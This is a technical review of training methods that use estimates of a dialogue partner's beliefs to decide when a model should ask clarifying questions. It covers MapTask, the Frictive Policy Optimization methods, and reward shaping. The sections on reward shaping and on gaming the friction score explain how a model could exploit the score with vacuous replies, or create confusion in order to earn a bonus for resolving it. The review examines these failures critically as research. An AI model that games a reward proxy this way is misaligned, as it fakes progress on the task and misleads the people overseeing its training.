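# Theory-of-mind estimates as a control signal in training dialogue models

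## What a theory-of-mind estimate is and where it can enter training

A theory-of-mind estimate is a system's inference about what a conversational partner believes, intends or will say, drawn from the dialogue and its context. The name comes from psychology, where theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. Since 2025, a small body of research has tried to use these estimates in training to teach language models when to ask a question, check an assumption, revise an answer or carry on. The work concerns collaborative dialogue, in which two parties share a task but not all of the information it requires.

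Recorded conversations between people show why this is hard. In the HCRC MapTask corpus (128 dialogues, 1991), two people hold slightly different maps, and neither can see the other's. The giver has a route on their map and must describe it so that the follower can draw it. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) traces one conversation in which the giver's map shows two places called "vast meadow" and the follower's map shows only one. The giver means the lower meadow. The follower asks about a vast meadow, and the giver confirms. The follower then settles on the one on their own map, which is the upper meadow, so both are confident but have different places in mind.

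Each person holds a first-order belief, which is a belief about the task. The giver thinks the landmark is the lower meadow, and the follower thinks it is the upper one. Each also holds a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the other believes or means. Both second-order beliefs are false, because each person thinks the other has the same meadow in mind as they do.

Common ground is what the participants in a dialogue mutually take to be established. On the standard account in linguistics, an utterance joins the common ground once the addressee has recognised and acknowledged it. This can happen even when the participants understand an expression differently. If neither notices, the result is silent divergence, which *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) calls "silent intent fixing". *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses the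 same phrase slightly differently, for a model that imposes one reading on an ambiguous request without asking.

Second-order beliefs matter because first-order beliefs alone do not show whether anyone has noticed the problem. If the follower had suspected that the giver meant a different meadow, the two would still have disagreed about the landmark, but the follower would probably have asked a question. In the actual dialogue, the mistake lasted about a turn. The follower remarked that the meadow was just below the blacksmiths and carpenters, which fits only the upper one, and the giver accepted this. Later the giver mentioned a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower could not locate it.

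Li and colleagues find a misunderstanding in 1.8% of references to landmarks overall. The rate is 12.0% for landmarks that appear twice on one map and once on the other, and 0.2% for landmarks that are identical on both maps. GPT-5 produced these labels and a single human annotator checked three of the 128 dialogues, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but the gap between 12.0% and 0.2% is too wide for labelling errors to be a serious concern. A partner who queried every landmark would catch more misunderstandings, but nearly all of the questions would be needless interruptions, so a model needs to learn when to ask.

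### The training methods in plain words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and training changes those probabilities. Supervised training, the simplest case, makes a given text more likely. Other methods use a comparison between texts or a score for a text.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same context, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model. DPO needs no separate model to score replies, but each pair records only which reply is better, not how much better it is or whether either reply is good.

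Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs a score, called a reward. The model produces several outputs for one prompt; in dialogue research these may be whole conversations. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four conversations earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A conversation scored this way also gets only one number. If the follower picks the wrong meadow at turn 3 and the route fails at turn 40, that number doesn't show that the mistake happened at turn 3.

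Reward shaping is one response to this difficulty. It adds terms to the reward that give guidance sooner, such as a small bonus for a useful question at turn 3. A known risk is that the model learns to collect the bonus and neglects the task.

Finally, a KL penalty limits how far training can move a model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two match. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The more heavily the penalty is weighted, the closer the model stays to its original behaviour.

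### Where an estimate can enter

Suppose a language model plays the follower and some procedure estimates which meadow the giver has in mind. One could use the estimate in at least seven ways.

| Entry point | What the estimate does | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | Joins the text that the model reads before replying | Control signal |
| Prediction target | Becomes something the model learns to produce | Extra lesson; controls nothing until something acts on it |
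| Gate on an action | Decides whether to ask, revise or proceed | Control signal |
| Choice of preference pairs | Decides which reply counts as the better one | Control signal, by way of the examples |
| Weight on the KL penalty | Sets how far the model may move in this context | Control signal |
| Per-turn reward term | Adds to or subtracts from the reward for a reply | Between control signal and final reward |
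| Final reward | Serves as the score of success | Final reward |

Model input is the simplest and oldest of these. *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MindDial, a system that estimates the speaker's own belief about the solution and the speaker's view of the partner's belief (the second-order belief), then words the next turn to close the gap between them. In one test, two agents each hold a private list of friends and must chat to find the one friend on both lists. Using both beliefs raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 10.67% to 24.33%. GPT-4's rate rose only from 75% to 76% with both beliefs, and fell to 69.67% with the second-order belief alone. GPT-4 may already have been inferring most of what the estimates provided. Zhu and colleagues also use model input, placing a short summary of beliefs before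 the dialogue and limiting it to what that participant could know.

A theory-of-mind estimate can be both a prediction target and a gate. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft. If the predicted reply signals dissatisfaction, the assistant revises the draft before showing it. The training text for those predictions comes from a language model that plays the user. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy propose a theoretical gate, arguing that a model should ask for clarification when the expected reduction in risk outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

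The remaining entry points affect what the model is taught, and most work on friction uses them. Friction here means resistance to immediate task completion, and also a numerical measure of when such resistance is warranted or useful. The first of these entry points is the construction of preference pairs. Where beliefs diverge, Zhu and colleagues prefer a reply that repairs the misunderstanding over one that merely acknowledges the instruction. Where beliefs agree, they reject the reply that asks a needless question. Standard DPO makes no further use of the estimate, so it gives serious and slight divergences the same weight.

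Setting the KL penalty by context avoids this. If the penalty is light where the estimated risk is high, the model can learn a lot from the meadow exchange while staying close to its old behaviour in the many exchanges where nothing is wrong. A per-turn reward term goes further by rewarding the model directly for friction, with more reward for a well-placed question than for a pointless one. The most extreme option is to drop the outside score and reward the model for the partner's inferred state of mind, such as a sense that the conversation has met the partner's needs.

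### Control signals and rewards

A control signal is a quantity that affects whether a model intervenes in a given context, or how strongly training acts on the model in that context. A separate measure scores success. An intervention is a turn in which the model clarifies, verifies, redirects or refuses instead of simply answering. A final reward is the score of an outcome, which training tries to maximise. A per-turn reward term steers behaviour in particular contexts, as a control signal does, but the model can also learn to increase it, as it can with a final reward.

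Where the estimate enters training matters because estimates of other minds are often wrong. If the estimate is a gate and wrongly indicates a divergence, the model asks an unnecessary question, and a task score that counts the user's time will reflect the waste. If the estimate is the final reward and tends to treat "okay, got it" as a sign of agreement, training will favour conversations full of "okay, got it", whether or not anyone has found the right meadow, and there is no second score to show the error.

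Zeng and colleagues' system is a clear example of the first kind. Its reward combines task performance with a small penalty for the user's effort, and accurate prediction is not rewarded by itself. The friction papers are harder to classify because Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy describe friction as a "constructive control signal", but one of their methods adds it to the reward. Under the definition above, "control signal" fits a friction-dependent KL weight well but a friction reward only partly.

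### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

An available estimate may not change what a model does, though everything above assumes that it will. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that partner. They measure literal theory of mind by the distance between predicted and actual behaviour, and functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that the best possible response to this partner would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

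Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play scores about 1 point per round less than perfect play, a shortfall called regret. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971 points per round, roughly the same as random play, because it did not act on its predictions. If it had played the winning answer to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048.

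Using model input as the entry point for the prediction may not fix this, at least when nothing trains the model to act on what it reads. Riemer and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B the partner's actual next move, which is stronger information than a prediction. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, compared with 0.083 for a simple tabular learner that had to discover everything through play.

A model can also play well while predicting its partner's moves poorly. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had a regret of only 0.074 per round while predicting the partner's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. Against a partner that copied moves, its regret rose to 0.906. These are old models playing very small games, so the numbers don't show how current systems would perform. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses the difference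 between predicting well and acting well as a "knowing-doing gap". In training research, a rise in prediction accuracy is not by itself evidence of better collaboration, so researchers have to measure collaboration separately.

### From tracking beliefs to training on them

Dialogue systems tracked beliefs long before large language models. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (Mannekote, 2023) describes "information-state" systems from around 2000 that stored private and shared beliefs separately and updated them by rule after each utterance. *MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) instead collected beliefs from human players. It recorded 100 games in which two people with different partial recipes built a material together in Minecraft. Every 75 seconds, a pop-up asked both players which steps were finished, who knew how to make what, and what each player was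 making at that moment. The questions were paired so that one player reported a belief and the other guessed it, and matching answers counted as common ground. Agreement about current activity rose from around 12% early in a game to over 60% by the end. Bara and colleagues then built models that predicted a partner's answers but did not choose what to say or do next. In 2023, MindDial used such an estimate as input to the model that wrote the reply.

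Proposals to use such estimates in optimisation are more recent. At a 2025 workshop, Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy introduced Frictive Policy Optimization (FPO), a family of training objectives that use friction to teach a model when to intervene. They extended it in a 2026 preprint, where friction also includes safety hazards and contradictions, and only one of its five components tracks the user's inferred intent. Zhu and colleagues tied friction much more closely to theory of mind by computing it from what each MapTask participant believes about the landmark and about the other participant's belief. Zeng and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Texas at Austin and Autodesk, trained on the partner's next reply instead of using friction scores.

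## The formal case for regulating training by estimated belief risk

Frictive Policy Optimization began as a three-page workshop paper. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Interactions*, argued that standard training teaches models to follow instructions even where a good collaborator would stop and question an assumption. They proposed adding a term to the reward:

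total reward = R_task + α × R_friction

R_task is the usual score for accuracy or helpfulness. R_friction measures how far the speaker reconsiders the evidence in a reply or prompts the partner to do so, and α sets how much that counts. A correct reply therefore gets a lower reward if it gives the partner nothing to reconsider, which is an odd incentive in the many exchanges where nothing is wrong. For example, a MapTask follower could collect the friction bonus every time by querying every landmark.

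Recorded dialogue gives little support to the idea that more friction is better. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, looked at OneCommon, a corpus in which two people see partly overlapping sets of dots and must agree on one dot. Pairs who failed talked longer and hedged more than pairs who succeeded. This suggests that the amount of friction is a poor guide to how well a conversation is going. It doesn't show that hedging does harm, because hard puzzles may well have caused both the hedging and the failures.

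In the 2026 preprint, Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy no longer reward friction for its own sake. They ask whether an intervention is worth its cost.

### The objective

The preprint treats a dialogue as a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each turn the model has a history h, which is everything it has seen and heard so far, and a belief state b, which is a probability distribution over facts it cannot observe. A MapTask follower's belief state might put 0.7 on the upper meadow and 0.3 on the lower one. The model chooses an action a and words a reply y. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing replies, that maximises

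J = expected sum over turns of γᵗ × (R_task − λ × C − η × R_risk)

C is the burden of an intervention, such as the partner's time. R_risk is epistemic risk, the later harm the model can expect from acting on beliefs that may be false. The weights λ and η set how much C and R_risk count against task reward, and γ makes later turns count for less. Risk is an average over the belief state. If drawing the route past the wrong meadow counts as a harm of 1 and drawing it past the right one counts as 0, the follower who picks the upper meadow runs a risk of 0.3.

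This objective involves a theory-of-mind estimate when the unobserved facts include what the partner means, as they do in the meadow case. It also applies to unobserved facts about chemistry or the weather, which require no such estimate.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also split the policy in two. One part chooses the kind of action, and the other words it:

π(a, y given h) = π_int(a given h) × π_gen(y given h and a)

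The available actions are to answer, clarify, verify, redirect or refuse, and answering has no intervention cost. The framework models the decision to ask a question at a given point separately from the question's wording. If the model chooses to clarify with probability 0.6 and then picks a particular question with probability 0.1, that question has an overall probability of 0.06. An ordinary language model produces only the words, so somebody has to label the actions or infer them from the text, which the preprint lists among the framework's limitations.

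### When a question is worth asking

The main theoretical result compares a direct answer with a clarifying question. According to Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, asking is better whenever

λ × cost of asking < η × (expected risk after answering − expected risk after asking)

If λ = 1, η = 0.5 and the penalty for asking is 0.1, the left side is 0.1. When a question would reduce the expected risk by 0.4, the right side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should ask. A reduction of only 0.1 makes the right side 0.05, so the model should answer. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.2. A designer who worries more about misunderstandings can raise η, which lowers the break-even point and makes the model ask more often.

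This is a sensible rule, but the proof sketch has a gap. It starts by splitting the value of each action into task reward, risk and intervention cost, and then compares only the risk and the cost. The task reward has dropped out, although none of the stated conditions makes it equal for the two actions. Usually it won't be equal. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy describe R_task as the immediate usefulness of producing content, and a question produces very little. With the missing term restored, asking is better only when

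λ × cost + (task reward from answering − task reward from asking) < η × risk reduction

Suppose answering earns 0.15 more in immediate task reward than asking. With a risk reduction of 0.4, the left side is now 0.25 and the right side is still 0.2, so the model answers, whereas the original condition would have it ask.

Later turns complicate this further. A question delays the task, which counts against asking when γ is below 1, but it may also make eventual success more likely. A full comparison must include the expected task reward over the rest of the dialogue, which could raise or lower the threshold. This omission is easy to fix by assuming equal task rewards or adding the term. But the threshold then depends on the task as well as the weights, so a designer cannot calculate it from λ, η and the cost alone.

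The size of the risk reduction is a harder problem because it depends heavily on how the clarifying question is worded. In the MapTask conversation, the follower's question about a vast meadow took up time and removed no risk, because both meadows fitted the description. Asking where the meadow was on the map would probably have exposed the mistake. The result compares kinds of action, so a model that learns when to clarify must also learn which question to ask.

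### Turning risk into a score

Nobody can observe R_risk directly, so Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy replace it with a score they call the friction functional. Four of its components measure what can go wrong with a reply, and a fifth measures what an intervention might achieve.

| Component | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (Unc) | absolute difference between conf(y given h) and acc(y, h) | Expressed confidence that differs from the estimated chance of being correct |
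| Contradiction (Contr) | max{0, NLI(y, h) − τ} | A reply that a classifier scores as contradicting the history by more than a tolerance τ |
| Hazard (Haz) | hazard present (1 or 0) × severity | A safety, legal or policy violation |
| Value conflict (ValConf) | KL(P(intent given h) ‖ P(intent given h and y)) | A reply that forces a change in the user's inferred intent |
| Information gain (InfoGain) | expected value of H(b now) − H(b next turn) | An action likely to reduce the entropy H, or spread, of the model's beliefs |

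The components combine as follows:

F- = w₁ × Unc + w₂ × Contr + w₃ × Haz + w₄ × ValConf

F+ = w₅ × InfoGain

F = F+ − F-

A high F- marks a dangerous reply, a high F+ marks a useful intervention, and F is the balance of the two.

In the meadow case, suppose the model gives each meadow a probability of 0.5. A reply that commits to the upper meadow might shift these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a value conflict of about 0.83. A question that leaves them at 0.5 gives a value conflict of zero. The even split has an entropy of 1 bit, so a question whose answer settles which meadow is meant has an information gain of 1 bit. If the model had already given one meadow a probability of 0.9, the information gain from the same question would be at most 0.47 bits.

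The value conflict becomes infinite if a reply completely rules out one reading, however unlikely that reading was, so any implementation has to set a minimum probability. Information gain counts all reductions in uncertainty equally. A follower who asks about the colour of the blacksmith's door may gain a full bit of information and be no closer to drawing the route. The uncertainty component has no obvious interpretation for a question, because questions are neither correct nor incorrect.

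When Zhu and colleagues applied the scheme to MapTask in *Mind the Gap*, they replaced these formulas with hand-set scores.

### What friction changes in each method

Friction-Augmented Rewards (FAR) puts friction in the reward. The 2026 version is

R′ = R_task + α × g(Risk) × F − β × C

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with estimated risk. If α and β are both 1, a question with F = 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1 adds 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 to the reward in a risky context where the gate is 0.9. In a safe context where the gate is 0.1, the same question lowers the reward by 0.04, since 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.04. Training therefore encourages the model to ask the question only in the risky context, a distinction the 2025 formula did not make.

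The model's selectivity depends entirely on the risk estimate. If the estimator returns middling values everywhere, the gate stays near one half and FAR is little more than the 2025 formula with a penalty for intervening. It is also unclear what the gate measures. The formula makes risk a function of the reply as well as the context. Taken literally, this means a safe question has low risk, so it closes its own gate and loses its bonus. The preprint's worked example avoids this by treating risk as a property of the situation, which seems to be what the method needs.

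Friction Preference Pairing (FPP) uses friction to choose training pairs. The base model produces several candidate replies to the same context, and one reply counts as better than another if it has a higher F+ and a lower F-. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(log [π(preferred reply) / π(rejected reply)])

where σ is the logistic function. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy describe this as a DPO-style loss, but it lacks two parts of DPO. There is no reference model, and there is no coefficient to set how strongly the comparison counts. As printed, nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point.

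A more serious flaw is that the rule for choosing pairs gives the model many examples of when to intervene and almost none of when to hold back. FPP requires the preferred reply to score higher on both measures, and a direct answer cannot beat even a needless question on F+. A direct answer has an information gain of about zero, while the expected gain from hearing a partner's reply to a question can be tiny but cannot be negative for a model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Zhu and colleagues had to invent a separate F+ score for answers to get around this problem, and in their main run the FPP model still intervened on every test item.

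Group-Relative Frictive Ranking (GRFR) applies friction to whole dialogues. The model plays out several dialogues from the same starting point, and each receives a score:

S = sum over turns of (R_task − λ × C − η × R_risk + μ × F)

As in GRPO, each dialogue's advantage is its score relative to the group's mean, but training divides it by the sum of the group's absolute advantages instead of the standard deviation. The score includes R_risk, which is unobservable, so no one can compute it as written. One could set η to zero, which the preprint allows, and rely on F alone, or estimate R_risk with F-, which would count the same estimate twice.

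Friction adds the most obvious value when every dialogue succeeds, because the model then learns nothing from task reward alone. Suppose friction brings the scores of four such dialogues to 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The mean is 1.1, the advantages are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the training weights are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. The model now learns to prefer the dialogues that handled uncertainty better. But the weights would be the same if the friction differences were a hundred times smaller, because normalizing the advantages removes their scale. A little noise in the friction score can therefore produce a full-sized update when task outcomes tie.

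Friction-Conditioned Trust Regions (FTR), which first appeared in the 2026 preprint, leave the reward alone and change how far the model may move from its base version:

KL(π(given h) ‖ π₀(given h)) ≤ ε₀ + κ × Risk(h)

Higher risk loosens the limit on divergence from the base model. With ε₀ = 0.05 and κ = 0.2, a context with a risk of 0.1 allows a divergence of 0.07, and one with a risk of 0.9 allows 0.23. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy defend this reversal of the usual practice in safe reinforcement learning, which takes smaller steps under uncertainty. Risk here means the danger posed by the base model's own behaviour. If the base model tends to guess which meadow the giver means, keeping the trained model close to it preserves the guessing.

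That defence works only if something else pushes the model towards better behaviour, because a looser limit lets the model change but doesn't make it improve. If the training objective rewards quick completion, FTR lets the model become hastier in the contexts where haste is most dangerous. The preprint concedes that a tighter limit would suit cases where risk reflects unstable learning. But the base model may behave badly in an ambiguous exchange where the training signal is also unreliable, and a single risk score cannot separate the two problems.

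### Is the right order enough?

FPO's estimates of risk are bound to be rough, but Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy argue that this is acceptable as long as F- ranks the possible replies in a given context in the same order as true risk does. They call this condition surrogate consistency, and they claim that when it holds, minimising F- leads to the same best policies as minimising true risk.

They assume this property and do not derive it from the five formulas. It is also too weak for their use of it, because any objective that weighs risk against cost needs the scale of the risk as well as the order. In the earlier example, λ = 1, η = 0.5 and asking costs 0.1. If the true risk is 0.5 for answering and 0.1 for asking, the reduction is 0.4, so the model should ask. If F- is exactly a quarter of the true risk, its values are 0.125 and 0.025. The order is still correct, but the reduction is now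 only 0.1, so the model answers.

Even if risk were the only thing that mattered, ranking individual replies correctly would not be enough across several turns. Suppose one strategy has risks of 0.5 and 0.5 on two turns, for a total of 1.0, and another has risks of 0 and 0.9, for a total of 0.9, so the second is better. If F- is the square of the true risk, it still ranks individual replies correctly, but the totals become 0.5 and 0.81, and the first strategy looks better. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which strategy is best, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms, but an arbitrary change that preserves only the order of the rewards can.

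The same mistake affects Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's claim that GRFR is robust to monotonic transformations of the score, meaning those that preserve order. Three dialogues with scores of 0, 1 and 2 have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so training neither encourages nor discourages the middle one. Cubing the scores preserves their order but gives 0, 1 and 8, with a mean of 3 and advantages of −3, −2 and 5. Training now discourages the middle dialogue.

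FAR's gate and FTR must rank contexts by risk, but surrogate consistency only compares replies within one context, so it is the wrong property for them. The preprint gives no argument that F- ranks contexts correctly. Zhu and colleagues did at least check that their MapTask scores were higher on average where the two participants had misunderstood each other.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also offer a weaker requirement, that wrong rankings be rare enough for training to still move in the right direction on average, but they do not say how rare that is. Wrong rankings that are rare before training also may not stay rare, because training makes replies with favorable scores more common, including those whose scores are wrong.

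### Friction as an addition to the reward

Adding a bonus to a reward can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, riding in circles earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had met the same problem in a 1998 experiment, where they rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

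Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ be

bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step towards the goal now earns points and a step away loses them. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the bonus comes to the same total whatever the model does. The best policy under the original reward therefore remains the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. Without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus for moving between states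 guarantees that the best policy stays the same, apart from trivial rescaling.

FAR's added term does not have this form in general, though its information-gain part comes close. If the potential is −H(b), the negative of the model's uncertainty, and there is no discounting, then the bonus for each step is the fall in entropy, which is the information gain. The gate breaks this match because its value can change between steps. Suppose the model makes a vague remark in a safe context, which leaves it unsure how the partner took it and raises its entropy by 1 bit. With the gate at 0.1, the model loses 0.1 in reward. The context now looks risky, so the gate rises to 0.9, and a question that clears up the confusion adds 0.9. After a 0.1 penalty for asking the question, the model has gained 0.7 in reward but knows nothing that it didn't know before. The term can therefore reward a model for creating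 confusion and then resolving it, much as the bicycle was rewarded for circling.

A designer could try to recover the guarantee by building friction from potentials, but these would have to depend on the reply as well as the state, because friction does. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that such potentials need a correction each time the model chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another solution, shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training so that only the task reward remains. That would suit friction only if the task reward already reflected the harm that misunderstandings do.

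The guarantee that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged may not be worth having here. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this guarantee holds for every possible task reward only if all policies do equally well under the added reward alone. A friction bonus that met this condition would not favor asking over guessing. FAR is meant to favor asking, so it has to give up the guarantee.

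The lack of a guarantee is therefore not a mistake in FAR, but it makes the result depend on the choice of the weights α and β. The proper target is the best policy under J, which already includes risk and cost, and no theorem connects the best policy under R′ to that target. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that poorly chosen weights can produce either constant intervention or none.

### Can a model game the friction score?

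A model trained on any proxy may learn to raise the proxy without achieving what it stands for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy argue that F resists this because it has several components, so a model that exploits one should lose on another. For example, they expect the information gain or value conflict components to penalise a model that avoids contradictions by producing vacuous text.

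Their own formulas don't support this. A vacuous reply contradicts nothing, poses no hazard and doesn't change the user's inferred intent, so its value conflict is zero. A model can easily be confident in a platitude and be right, so the reply's uncertainty score is about zero as well. Its information gain is also zero, which only means it earns no bonus. The total is F = 0, which is better than the score of a helpful answer with a small calibration error. Only the task reward discourages vacuous text, and it would do so without any friction term.

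Using several components can protect against a loophole in one of them if they fail independently, but in FPO they may well not. Suppose the follower is 99% sure that the giver means the upper meadow, and is wrong. The value conflict of committing to the upper meadow is close to zero, because the inferred intent hardly moves. The entropy of the belief is 0.08 bits, so the expected information gain from asking a question is almost zero. If the estimate of accuracy comes from the same belief, confidence and estimated accuracy match. Nothing in the history contradicts the reply. No component detects a problem, even though this is the kind of silent divergence that friction is supposed to catch.

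The problem lies in the objective, so a better proxy would not solve it. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy define R_risk as an average over the model's own beliefs, so a confident false belief makes the risk small. Scoring such a case as risky requires information that the model lacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu and colleagues supply this information by computing friction offline from both participants' beliefs. However, two of the four parts of F- depend on the same field, which GPT-5 extracts from the dialogue.

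Using different models for different components may not make the errors independent either. In their OneCommon and MapTask study, Zhu and colleagues showed three language models both maps and asked whether the giver and the follower meant the same landmark. All three misjudged the same 35 of 100 difficult references. When the models saw only the giver's map and answered a narrower question, they shared only one error, so the overlap depends a good deal on the question.

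Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy are more cautious in the preprint's conclusion than in its main argument. They accept that training on F may produce policies that game the measure, and they leave open how sensitive their methods are to errors in F.

### Theory without experiments

The case in the 2026 preprint is theoretical. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy write that they have not presented large-scale empirical results, but they report no smaller experiments either. The closest they come is a worked example in which a person asks for a red block on the tall stack next to the blue one, and the scene contains two tall stacks and two blue blocks. They label the friction of acting, asking and pointing out the ambiguity as high or low, and infer what each method would favour without training a model. They also write that their 2025 paper demonstrated the feasibility of the first three methods, but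 that paper contains no experiment. According to Zhu and colleagues, the first empirical implementation was the separate Frictional Agent Alignment Framework.

The preprint proposes ways to test FPO, including tasks with missing instructions, hidden hazards or contradictions that emerge over several turns, but some of its measures would need changes first. The formula for calibration error averages the gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right, counted as 1 or 0. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average gap is 0.42 if its stated confidence is always 70% but 0.30 if it is always 100%, so the measure favours overconfidence. The repair score counts how often a detected contradiction leads to a repair, so a model that contradicts itself ten times and repairs each one scores 10, while a model that never contradicts itself scores 0.

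## Measuring divergent beliefs in recorded dialogue

Using friction to regulate training requires an estimate of what the participants in a dialogue believe. Several of the researchers behind the friction papers started with the easier problem of tracking what a group has agreed on.

### Tracking what a group has agreed

*Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of three people who find the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. The system keeps separate lists of open questions, claims with some evidence behind them, and facts that everyone accepts. In one recording, a participant says the red and blue blocks look "fairly equal", which puts that claim on the evidence list. Another replies "yeah, I suppose", which moves it to the list of facts. The first participant then says both blocks weigh 10 grams, but the other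 answers "wait, let's see", so this claim stays on the evidence list.

Even people find these moves hard to label. Two annotators reached a Cohen's κ of 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. *TRACE* (2025) describes a real-time version of the tracking that follows the open questions fairly well but often fails to reclassify evidence as fact.

Everyone in that task sees the same blocks. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) removes this shared view. Three "directors" each get a picture of one side of a Lego structure, without knowing which side it is, and instruct a builder who has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The task ends when all three directors agree that the structure fits their pictures, whether or not it matches the original. The team recorded 33 groups and has fully annotated ten. One of the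 ten got the structure wrong even after 54 minutes, compared with an average of seven minutes for the others.

Two annotators marked whether each speaker accepted, doubted or denied each claim about the blocks, with an agreement of κ = 0.81. A set of rules then treats what people see, do and say as what they believe, and adds a claim to the common ground once at least two people accept it. To test the rules, Zhu and colleagues compared the resulting common ground with the structure on the table, using a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average score at the end of the dialogue was 0.37. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored 0.67 when it predicted the structure from the same annotations, while GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a backup, scored 0.25. When the models predicted the common ground instead, the best score against the rules' output was 0.36. Two models matched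 the rules perfectly on the group that failed, but only because that group had almost no common ground.

This way of annotating the puzzle hides most cases of silent divergence, although the puzzle seems well suited to producing them. The software replaces a phrase such as "the red block" with a specific block, based on what the builder does next. If the builder picks up the wrong red block, the software records that block as the one the director meant. Catching a mistake like the one about the vast meadow requires a separate record of what each person had in mind.

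### What the MapTask labels contain

Li and colleagues created such a record for MapTask. The corpus uses 16 pairs of maps, with eight conversations for each pair. Of its 267 landmarks, 132 are identical on both maps, 99 appear on only one map, 20 have a different name on each map, and 16 appear twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's. The corpus designers put the unshared copy of each duplicated landmark closer to the route than the shared one, so the giver often has reason to mention the copy that the follower can't see.

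The labels cover 13,077 references, which are phrases that pick out a landmark. For each one, GPT-5 recorded which landmark the speaker meant, then answered a fixed series of yes-or-no questions: whether the speaker was only asking if the landmark exists, whether the dialogue shows how the addressee took the phrase, whether the addressee understood the words, and whether the addressee linked the phrase to a particular landmark. If so, GPT-5 recorded which landmark it was and whether the addressee had to imagine it because it was missing from their own map.

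A reference is aligned if the two landmarks match and misunderstood if they differ. It is pending if the addressee has not settled on a landmark. The corpus has 9,435 aligned, 3,403 pending and 239 misunderstood references.

In the three conversations that one of the researchers checked, GPT-5 made at least one error on 28 of the 504 references, or 5.6%. That rate is good for most purposes, but misunderstandings make up only 1.8% of references, so the results for them could change a lot if many of the errors fell in that group. GPT-5 also worked from text, in which a doubtful "mmhmm" looks the same as a confident one. In one conversation, the giver mistook the finish for the start, which confused the pair for nearly half the dialogue, and GPT-5 missed it. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to GPT-5 having both maps, which neither participant did.

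The pending label also covers different situations. In their paper on perceptual asymmetry, Zhu and colleagues found that 1,604 of the 3,403 pending references are routine questions about whether a landmark exists, while in 977 the addressee tried and failed to link the phrase to a landmark. Such failures account for 38.2% of pending references to duplicated landmarks, but only 8.7% of those to landmarks that are identical on both maps. A model that treated every pending reference as a warning sign would interrupt many conversations that were going well.

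Zhu and colleagues also followed each landmark through its whole conversation. Speakers reached agreement and later lost it for 38.9% of duplicated landmarks, compared with 9.9% of identical ones. The vast meadow is one example. So a good question at turn 3 may not be enough. A model also has to remember that the name is still ambiguous.

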